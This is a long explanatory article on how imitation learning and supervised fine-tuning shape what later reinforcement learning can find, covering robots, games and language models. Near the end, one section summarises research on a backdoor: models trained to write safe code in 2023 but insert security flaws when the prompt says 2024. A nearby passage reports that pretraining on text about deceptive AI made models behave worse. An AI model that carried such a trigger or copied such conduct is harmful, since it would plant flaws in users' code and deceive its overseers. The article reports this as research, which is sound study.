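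A limit on attempts is far more common, and designers can relax it by allowing more attempts, improving the starting policy or changing what the agent tries. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) took the last approach. During training, they added one of five general instructions, such as advice to look for symmetry, to some of the prompts and taught the model to reproduce the resulting correct answers without the instruction. This raised first-attempt accuracy by 5.0% in a model with 1.7 billion weights. It didn't improve a model with 4 billion weights, for which the instructions hadn't increased the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

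Training time matters because the exploring policy keeps changing. A test of the starting policy, even with 1,024 attempts, measures only what it can find before reinforcement learning changes it. In the string task, the model reached the hardest problems only after practice had made the shortcuts common, and most of the effect appeared after 5,000 rounds. But more training doesn't reliably widen the range of problems a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' run, each additional 150 steps reduced pass@256, and the training included no intermediate problems designed to lead the model from what it could already solve to what it couldn't.

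## Which kind of imitation prepares a policy best

Designers can also change what reinforcement learning can find by changing the imitation that comes before it. The clone that performs best before reinforcement learning isn't always the best one to start from. In Minecraft, the house-building clone crafted far more than the early-game clone but was a worse starting point. Later experiments with robots and language models found more such cases, and some suggest why they occur.

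### A clone with five examples

Suppose designers have recorded 500 kart races to train a clone, and only five of them cross a patch of ice, where skilled players coast 10% of the time. The chance that nobody coasts in any of those five is $0.9^5$, or 59%, in which case the clone would never coast on ice. With 50 recorded crossings, the chance would be only 0.5%.

As with the hidden ramp, one missing action reduces demonstrator action coverage, $\gamma$, to zero, and practice with the clone can't make up for it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that when the dataset is small, cloning leaves out a needed action at least half the time on some tasks.

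Making the clone act at random now and then restores the missing action, but it also introduces mistakes at steps where all the recordings agree. *Posterior behavioural cloning* adds variety only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It begins by treating every possible mix of actions as equally likely, then weights each mix by how well it fits the recordings. If the recordings contain $n$ visits to a state, and the demonstrator took action $a$ in $n_a$ of them, the weighted average is

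$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n_a+1}{n+A},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions. After five crossings without coasting, coasting gets a probability of 1/9, or 11%. At a step where all 500 recordings show the same action, each of the other three gets only 1/504, or 0.2%. The final policy follows the ordinary clone most of the time and this posterior policy in a small share of cases, which is one in 20 for a race of this length.

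The table compares the two remedies when no recording shows coasting and all 500 recordings agree at the other 19 steps.

| Policy | Chance of coasting on the ice | Chance of at least one wrong action in the other 19 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 0% | 0% |
| Clone that acts at random 2.2% of the time | 0.56% | 27% |
| Clone mixed with the posterior policy | 0.56% | 0.6% |

The mixed policy still rarely coasts, so it needs about 18 times as many crossings as the demonstrators to try coasting. In general, Wagenmaker and colleagues show that for rare actions this factor is roughly the number of actions plus the number of steps. They also prove that the mixture keeps the ordinary clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and that no method with that guarantee can achieve much better coverage than about $1/A$. The extra variety reduces performance little because it comes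 in states where the clone has so few examples that it may well be wrong anyway.

### Robots that start equal and finish apart

A robot rarely sees exactly the same camera image twice, so designers can't count visits to each state. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead trained a group of networks on different random resamplings of the recordings. The networks' predicted actions tend to differ more where there are fewer recordings. The researchers then trained the clone on the recorded actions plus random noise, adding more noise where the predictions differed more. The whole process is still supervised learning and needs no reward.

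They tested it in two robot simulators with human demonstrations. In one set of tests, each clone attempted a task 2,000 times, and they trained a value function on the successes and failures. At each step, the clone then proposed several actions, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value.

| Simulated task | Ordinary clone, before practice | Posterior clone, before practice | Ordinary clone, after | Clone with equal noise everywhere, after | Posterior clone, after |
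|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

The ordinary and posterior clones had almost equal success rates before practice, so a designer would have had little reason to choose between them on that basis. After practice, they were 27 percentage points apart on the kitchen tasks, though the difference on Square is small enough to be due to chance. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere also helped in most cases, but it made the robot less precise. When the task was to put a bowl in a drawer, the clone with uniform noise also interfered with an unrelated plate. The posterior clone kept its variation around the bowl, which was hard to pick up.

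This way of choosing actions depends heavily on coverage, because the robot can only pick from the actions the clone proposes. But the posterior clone also did better when a policy-gradient method changed its weights. On Square, it reached 75% success with about half as many attempts as the ordinary clone.

The researchers then recorded ten demonstrations of a person steering a real robot arm to put a toy corn cob in a pot, and let each clone practise for 100 attempts. They also tried a second task, picking up a banana, for which they had no demonstrations.

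| Real task | Ordinary clone, before and after practice | Posterior clone, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 of 20, then 5 of 20 | 7 of 20, then 13 of 20 |
| Pick up banana | 2 of 20, then 10 of 20 | 4 of 20, then 16 of 20 |

If the two clones were equally good on the banana task after practice, a gap of six or more successes would appear about one time in ten. The corn result is harder to explain by chance, though part of that gap existed before practice.

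It is less clear why the posterior clone did better. On the Lift task, the benefit came from having better actions to choose from in the final test, although Wagenmaker and colleagues had expected a wider range of actions to help by producing more informative experience. They used one clone to collect experience during practice and another to propose actions in the test. When the ordinary clone collected experience and the posterior clone proposed actions, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time, about as often as when the posterior clone did both. With the roles swapped, success fell to 29.4%. They couldn't separate the two roles in the other reinforcement learning methods they used, where a wider range of actions may also help exploration.

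Some departures from ordinary cloning do not help. On Lift, an alternative method that trains the policy to visit the same states as the demonstrator succeeded only 25.5% of the time before practice and 47.6% after it. The posterior clone also performed worse, both before and after practice, when the researchers added too much noise.

### When a better test score leads to a worse result

Many companies that build language models have one team for supervised fine-tuning and another for reinforcement learning, and the first team tries to pass on the model with the highest test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) tested whether that model is the best one to start reinforcement learning from. They fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained them with GRPO. In one set of runs with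 an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

They found two common ways to raise the score after fine-tuning without raising the score after reinforcement learning. The first is to repeat the same examples many times. A Mistral model that went through its examples eight times instead of twice did better after fine-tuning but visibly worse after reinforcement learning. Still, with the same computing budget, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The second way is to choose the shortest solutions. The model learns these quickly because they resemble what it already writes, but it then gains less from reinforcement learning than a model trained on solutions of varied length.

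Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-4B base model substantially raised its test score before reinforcement learning but did not improve the final result. Repeating the fine-tuning examples made the final result worse.

DFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning, is a sharper example. It weights each token, or piece of text, by the probability the model currently gives it, so a token at 90% counts nine times as much as one at 10%. Training makes the favoured tokens more probable, which increases their weight further, while the model learns less and less from the others. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) proposed taking the weights from the model as it was before fine-tuning, so that they stay fixed. One version they tried uses the original model's probabilities as weights, and the other ignores tokens that the original model ranked low and counts the rest equally.

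The table shows their results for a base model with 8 billion weights, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Supervised method | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| Fixed weights from original probabilities | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
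| Fixed selection of tokens | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

DFT led ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points before reinforcement learning and trailed it by 3 afterwards. Wang and colleagues think DFT had limited the model to too few lines of reasoning, leaving reinforcement learning little to select from. In a separate test on another model, DFT made many token choices nearly certain. But on a model with 1.5 billion weights, DFT still led on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, by 35.2% to 32.2%.

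A policy can also score well before reinforcement learning and be a good starting point for it, since both fixed-weight versions beat ordinary fine-tuning on pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning. In a related approach, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises changes to the directions in which the original model's weight matrices act most strongly, while leaving other directions free. On three models, its results after reinforcement learning were better than or close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

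### Language models without a supervised start

Designers could avoid any narrowing from supervised fine-tuning by skipping it. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the best-known pair of models trained with and without this step. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on chosen examples of reasoning. R1-Zero learned to work through hard problems at length, but its writing was often difficult to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable solutions, which it called a "cold start".

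Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from DeepSeek's report. Kang and colleagues cite it for the view that a supervised start is necessary, while Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, cite it as proof that sophisticated reasoning can emerge without demonstrations. R1-Zero shows that a supervised start isn't necessary for learning to reason, at least with a strong base model. It still began with imitation, though, because pretraining is a form of imitation. Comparing R1-Zero with R1 can't show how much the cold start improved R1's reasoning, because R1 also went through further rounds of both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

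Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. From each copy, they ran reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning used one worked solution per problem, while reinforcement learning used only the final answers and a small reward for correct formatting.

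After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt success on school arithmetic problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning did about as well as the usual sequence, even though it used no worked solutions.

Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. In the usual sequence, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 a great deal, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model when the model has already been fine-tuned on solutions to the same problems.

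This bears on the dispute about sharpening. Both routes ended with similar pass@32 scores, well above the base model's, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning left the model with a narrower range of solutions than direct reinforcement learning did. When fine-tuning came first, most of the gain happened before reinforcement learning began, so training looks like sharpening if measured from the fine-tuned model but like expansion if measured from the base model. The tests also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas the studies that found base models overtaking trained ones allowed hundreds.

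More varied demonstrations changed the result. When the researchers used all of the dataset's correct solutions, about 23 per problem, supervised fine-tuning alone beat both direct reinforcement learning and the full sequence on pass@8 and pass@32. A model trained on one solution per problem has the same limitation as the kart clone with five crossings, because its demonstrations leave out most of the good options. Collecting 23 solutions per problem is expensive, though, unless a stronger model writes them.

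Bansal and colleagues also averaged the two kinds of update at every step instead of running them in sequence. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, averaging gave the highest pass@32 from every saved copy. It also preserved performance on subjects other than mathematics, which fine-tuning had reduced by several points. But its pass@1 was lower than that of either direct reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone.

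### When a supervised start is worth having

On harder, competition-style problems, direct reinforcement learning still helped, but it stayed behind the usual sequence throughout pretraining. A model four times as large didn't close the gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining narrowed it considerably. The base model apparently needs to have imitated enough relevant material in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

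Direct reinforcement learning was also unreliable on the earliest copies. Some runs that started from copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve, although they differed from successful runs only in the random numbers used. The 18% figure comes from the successful runs.

Rombach and colleagues found that whether a supervised start helps can depend on the model, even on the same task. They trained two models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into diagrams in a strict format. The reward combined automatic scores for whether a diagram was well formed, easy to read and faithful to the description. They judged a supervised start indispensable for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it was largely redundant, and fine-tuning first made the diagrams less faithful to the descriptions after reinforcement learning.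 They recommend basing the decision to fine-tune first on what the base model can already do. That fits Qu's small-model experiment, in which Qwen3-1.7B made no progress until it had been trained on 100 examples of the combined operations.

### Copying an expert or learning from its corrections

A model that needs demonstrations may benefit more from some kinds than others. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as customer service agents for an airline and a shop, using a larger model as the expert. In one method, the smaller model imitated the expert's successful conversations. In the other, the smaller model handled the customers, and the expert then reviewed every step, explained each mistake and gave a better action. The smaller model learned to produce both the explanation and the correction. Like DAgger, the second method gives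 the learner advice about situations that its own actions lead to.

The researchers then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model from three starting points. Before this training, the base model completed 47.8% of held-out tasks, the copy of the expert 53.3%, and the model trained on corrections 60.3%. The copy of the expert earned more reward than the base model during training but ended up no better on the held-out tasks. The model trained on corrections finished about 5 points ahead of both and took about 60 steps to match the base model's best result.

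Zeng and colleagues suspect that the copy had learned details of the expert's solutions to particular training tasks. Reinforcement learning used the same tasks, so it reinforced those details, which didn't help on new ones. They didn't test this explanation directly. The comparison involved one model and 60 held-out tasks, so a 5-point lead amounts to three tasks. The expert could also see the reference answers when it wrote its corrections. The same expert model played the customers and helped judge the results, which might have favoured an agent trained on its advice.

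Copying the expert can also fail before reinforcement learning begins. In a simulated online shop, the expert bought the right item 53.1% of the time. Three smaller models did so 24% to 43% of the time before training, but only 15% to 19% after copying the expert. They had learned to keep searching as it did, but not when to stop and buy. Models trained on corrections reached 59% to 65%.

### How to tell a good start in advance

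A reinforcement learning run in Kang and colleagues' experiments took up to five days, so a reliable test of the starting policy would save a lot of computing. They compared three measures. One was pass@1, the usual test score. Another was the *held-out loss*, which is the cloning loss on worked solutions that the model hasn't trained on. It rises when a model has memorised its examples, even while pass@1 is still improving. The third was pass@64, which they estimated from 256 answers to each problem. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the estimate is

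$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts scores 1.6% on pass@1 but 69% on pass@64, so pass@64 is more sensitive to rare successes.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure's predictions and the final results, where 1 means the measure ranked all the models correctly. The first number in each cell is for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the second is for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

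| Measure before reinforcement learning | Varying amounts of training on one dataset | Different sets of examples |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.69, 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94, 0.90 | Not comparable |
| pass@64 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.94, 0.98 |

The held-out loss takes little compute to measure, but it can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of solutions, because a model predicts unfamiliar solutions less accurately even if it solves problems well. The chess scaling law has the same limit. Pass@64 was the best measure for choosing between datasets, but it was less good at predicting the exact final score when the amount of training varied. For Mistral, it explained 57% of the variation, compared with 79% for the held-out loss. These figures are all for mathematics and GRPO, and Kang and colleagues left Qwen out of the comparison because fine-tuning made so little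 difference to its final results.

Bansal and colleagues found a similar relationship in models that hadn't been fine-tuned. Copies with a higher pass@k generally did better after reinforcement learning. But when two runs from the same copy turn out differently, as some early runs did, no measure of the starting policy can predict which run will fail.

In Wang and colleagues' results, DFT had a higher pass@16 than ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning but scored lower on both measures afterward. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a narrow policy. On a related model, DFT did well with a few attempts, but its success rate levelled off sooner than the others' as the number of attempts grew.

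Coverage is harder to measure, because designers rarely know how often the demonstrator would have taken each action. Wagenmaker and colleagues also point out that good coverage doesn't guarantee efficient reinforcement learning. The agent may try the right action and still need many attempts to learn that it was right.

Training rewards are not a safe substitute for these tests. In one pair of runs from Bansal and colleagues' earliest copy, the training rewards were nearly identical, yet one run improved substantially on new problems and the other hardly improved. Zeng and colleagues' copy of the expert also looked better than the base model on training reward. In both cases, the difference showed only on problems kept out of training.

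## Whether reinforcement learning replaces copied habits with the rewarded goal

Even if the reward measures exactly what the designers want, reinforcement learning may not stop the clone from following a cue that merely coincided with success, like the red banner over the finish line. In the kart example, the agent stopped following the banner only if following it sometimes made the agent lose, and only as fast as it tried other actions. Experiments with real networks partly match this result. In some, a correct reward quickly broke a bad habit, while in others training strengthened habits that the reward did not favour.

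### Braking because the brake light is on

Clones do pick up such cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a clone that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the clone learns to brake when the light is on. A second clone, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, has to watch for pedestrians instead and drives well.

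The training loss does little to prevent this. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames at a time, with 180 frames in between. A clone that brakes whenever the light was on in the previous frame is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it predicts 99% of the driver's actions correctly. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light never comes on. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a clone treats a consequence of an action, or something else that accompanies the action, as the reason for it.

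De Haan and colleagues cite results from a driving simulation based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied a lot between runs. In their own tests, De Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in three Atari games. In Pong, the clones that saw the number predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

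Their remedy used reward to choose which inputs the policy should ignore. They trained one network that could ignore any subset of its inputs, so it contained a separate policy for each subset. For Pong, they first compressed the screen into 30 numbers, which gives about a billion subsets. That was too many to try, so they played episodes with a sample and estimated how much each input raised or lowered the score. In two simple control tasks, a few tens of episodes were enough to find the policy that ignored the misleading input. In Pong and another Atari game, the chosen policy did as well as a clone that had never seen the printed number.

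Asking the expert for the right action also worked in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think it failed there because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well. So reward provided information about the right cue that more demonstrations didn't.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, because the reward was used to choose among policies that cloning had already produced, including one that ignored the cue. A policy gradient instead has to change a single policy step by step. Following the brake light is also an easy habit to expose, because a clone that never brakes will soon hit something. Unlike following the red banner, following the light lowers the reward as soon as the clone drives for itself.

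*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading cue to simplified environments by hand. It describes a version that arises naturally, in which a clone that sees several past frames infers the previous action and repeats it. Its remedy needs no practice in the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem and trains clones to attend to the parts of the picture that people looked at while playing. Both methods are meant to remove the habit before reinforcement learning begins.

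### Steering a clone of human players to one jump pad

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary reinforcement learning on a clone in the video game Bleeding Edge. Players start at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, which throw them onto the main map. The run takes about ten seconds. People use all three pads, depending on where their opponents are, but the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same one.

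An agent trained to imitate 9,875 hours of human play reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 episodes, most often the middle one. An agent that acted at random never reached one. Fine-tuning the imitation agent on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad, raised its success rate to 89% and spread its choices more evenly, with just over 30% of runs ending at the left pad.

Jelley and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between runs. A program made the comparisons, ranking runs that reached the chosen pad above runs that reached another pad, and runs that reached any pad above runs that reached none. They then used this reward to train the agent with the plain policy gradient for 9,600 episodes, about a day of play. When they chose the left pad, the agent learned to reach it almost every time.

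The right pad was harder, and the agent's success rate there stalled at about 40%. Only 1% of the fine-tuned clone's successful runs to the right pad had begun at the two starting points on the right side of the island. Half of all episodes begin at those points, so an agent that always succeeded from the other two and never from these would succeed 50% of the time. The agent was almost never rewarded for reaching the right pad from those points, which is another case of the coverage problem. Starting from the clone before fine-tuning made success rates on the two pads more nearly equal, because that clone took more varied routes, but the agent learned more slowly and its final success rate was lower.

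One more round of cloning worked. The researchers picked the 20% of the agent's recorded runs with the highest predicted reward, trained the agent to imitate them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The agent then reached the right pad nearly every time.

Reward can therefore make an agent do what its designers want instead of what people did, at least when the clone already does the desired thing fairly often and every episode shows whether it did. The experiment is less informative about the agent's goal, because Jelley and colleagues tested the agent on the same island, with the pads in the same places. An agent that seeks the left pad and one that has memorised four routes to that spot would both score close to 100%. The researchers also changed only the last layers of the network, so most of what it had learned from people was unchanged.

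### When one copied style crowds out the others

Language models learn many ways of doing the same task from their training text, and reinforcement learning tends to keep only one. To see which one, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025, *Echo Chamber*) trained models from random weights on text they had chosen. The text included three collections of worked solutions to mathematics problems, all written by other language models. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use code in recognisably different formats, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to school arithmetic problems and tracked which format each answer followed.

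Models with 150 million weights settled almost entirely on one format within the first pass through the problems, when their accuracy also rose most. In most runs, they settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM, the more accurate of the two.

But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the result reversed. The model began with a similar mix of answers, and TinyGSM-style answers were again more accurate, but during training the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1-style answers. Its accuracy fell as it did so, even though the reward was exactly right.

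Barzdukas and colleagues' theorem rules this out in the long run, but only for an agent that chooses among fixed policies. A network also changes how well it carries out each style, and it learns from a limited number of samples. Under these conditions, a correct reward evidently doesn't guarantee that the network will settle on the better habit.

Model size also affected which format won out. A model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on the same mixture as one of the small models, settled on ordinary language, even though that format had been its rarest at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. The larger model still performed better than the small one by the end. So neither the most common habit nor the one that works best at the start is sure to survive.

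Training can also strengthen habits that don't affect the reward. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one small model on TinyGSM alone. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly followed that collection's conventions, such as copying the question into a comment at the top of the program. It also settled on one kind of quotation mark, though Python accepts either. The toy model of the kart agent predicts something similar.

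A stronger KL penalty preserved some ordinary-language answers alongside the favoured code format, with about the same accuracy on the first attempt.

These are differences in method, and every format leads to an answer that the reward can check, so they don't show that a model kept a wrong goal. The models also learned more than a preferred format. After practising only on school arithmetic, the 1-billion-weight model trained on all three collections improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on harder competition problems.

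### Better scores from random rewards

Amplification doesn't require a meaningful reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's models for mathematics, with several rewards of decreasing quality. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and it solved 49.4% of them before this training.

| What the reward paid for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
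|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had an even chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside the required box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

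Shao and colleagues traced part of the Qwen model's gain to a habit from pretraining. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code and then predicted its output because it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half the gain.

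They also changed the habit directly. When they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models they tried. But code doesn't fully explain the gains from training, because the model still gained as much on MATH-500 when they rewarded a wrong answer only if it contained no Python.

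### How training without information can strengthen a habit

GRPO scores answers relative to their group's average, so the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel out over time. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, which limits how far a single round of training can move the policy.

Clipping works on the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the algorithm ignores any further upward push, and once it falls below 0.8, it ignores any further downward push. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with an old probability of 85%. It passes the lower limit when it falls below 68%, and from there only upward pushes count. To pass the upper limit, it would have to exceed 102%, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore raise this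 token's probability but never lower it. A token that starts at 50% can reach both limits, 40% and 60%, so clipping does not favor it in this way.

Strong habits therefore become stronger, whether or not they are good. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased code use or the score, and results rose or fell by chance from run to run.

When correct answers were rewarded, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first used more code, then gradually less as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B initially wrote code in 92% of its answers, although it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Rewarding correct answers made it stop writing code. Averaged over the rewards that had this effect, 94% of its improvement came from problems on which it switched to ordinary language. This is probably the clearest case in these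 experiments of reinforcement learning breaking a harmful habit that a model had copied, and the model was already using the better method in about 8% of its answers.

### Did the Qwen model already know the answers?

Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the random-reward result. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Neither model reproduced any problems from a set published after the Qwen model. They concluded that the test problems had been in Qwen's pretraining text, often with solutions, and that random rewards mainly helped the model recall them.

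To check this, they generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Only the accurate reward steadily improved performance on these. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 2025 competition whose problems were written after all their models had finished pretraining. The correct reward was clearly best, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

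Later work hasn't fully settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards with clipping mostly change how varied a model's answers are, using training problems that its authors believe Qwen hadn't seen. Unseen training problems don't rule out leaked test problems, which Wu and colleagues found. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers inside the network that are involved in a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. However, it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

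Under each explanation, the random reward taught the model no mathematics. It brought out something the model had already learned by imitating text, either a way of working or the answers themselves. A rising score during reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that the reward has given the agent a new goal, unless the score doesn't rise when the same training uses an uninformative reward.

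### Copied conduct that the reward never tests

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a copied habit that later training never punished. They used supervised training to teach language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The habit largely survived further supervised training and reinforcement learning meant to make the models helpful and harmless, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

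The researchers planted the habit on purpose, and the later training didn't include the prompts that triggered it, so the models lost no reward for it. The result shows that a habit can last through reinforcement learning that doesn't trigger it, but gives little evidence of how long a habit would last if it lowered the reward.

Models may also pick up habits that nobody deliberately taught them. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, including stories in which they deceive or attack people, and a model trained on this text might learn to behave like the systems described. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment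 score from 45% to 9%.

The differences shrank but remained after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training can include supervised methods as well as reinforcement learning, so this is not direct evidence about what survives reinforcement learning. But the result does support both the view that a model can copy bad conduct from text about AI and the view that designers can use the same process to give it a better starting point.

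### Agents that learned the wrong goal without copying anyone

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO and no demonstrations, and the agents still learned wrong goals. So if a clone keeps following the wrong cue after reinforcement learning, the demonstrations may not be the cause.

Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

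They found the same pattern in other games:

- An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, out of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

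The last case is a little different, because collecting keys helped the agent get the reward in training. The agent seems to have learned to value keys for their own sake.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variety, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

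These results rule out the claim that wrong goals come only from imitation, but they leave open whether imitation makes wrong goals more likely. A cloned agent could start out relying on a cue that reinforcement learning would have found anyway, or on one that an agent learning without demonstrations would never have noticed.

### What a score can show about a goal

Even in a game as simple as CoinRun, an agent's behaviour can be consistent with several goals. An agent that runs to the end of the level may be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests that favoured "move right". They also found that different parts of the same agent had learned different proxies. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location, so the agent may not have a single goal.

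An agent can also reach the rewarded goal often without pursuing it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels where the coin could be anywhere, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up by accident. The difference of 3.63 points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

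A useful test therefore needs levels in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these *distinguishing* levels. In its version of the keys game, most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish the two goals, because an agent that seeks keys soon runs out of keys to collect and opens chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent wastes time on long detours for keys.

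### How to separate copied proxies from learned ones

An experiment in CoinRun could test where the wrong goal comes from. Researchers could record some people playing levels where the coin is always at the end and others playing levels where its position varies, then train a clone on each set of recordings. They would give both clones and an agent with random weights the same reinforcement learning, with the coin always at the end, and then test all three on levels where the coin is well away from the shortest route.

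| Starting policy | If the agent mostly keeps what it copied | If reinforcement learning mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No copied goal, so this is the baseline | Runs to the end |
| Clone, coin always at the end | Runs to the end more often than the baseline | Runs to the end about as often as the baseline |
| Clone, coin in varied places | Goes for the coin | Gradually stops going for the coin |

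The second clone would show whether a good copied goal can survive training that gives it no advantage. If it can, designers could fix some wrong goals by choosing better demonstrations, without changing the reward or the training levels.

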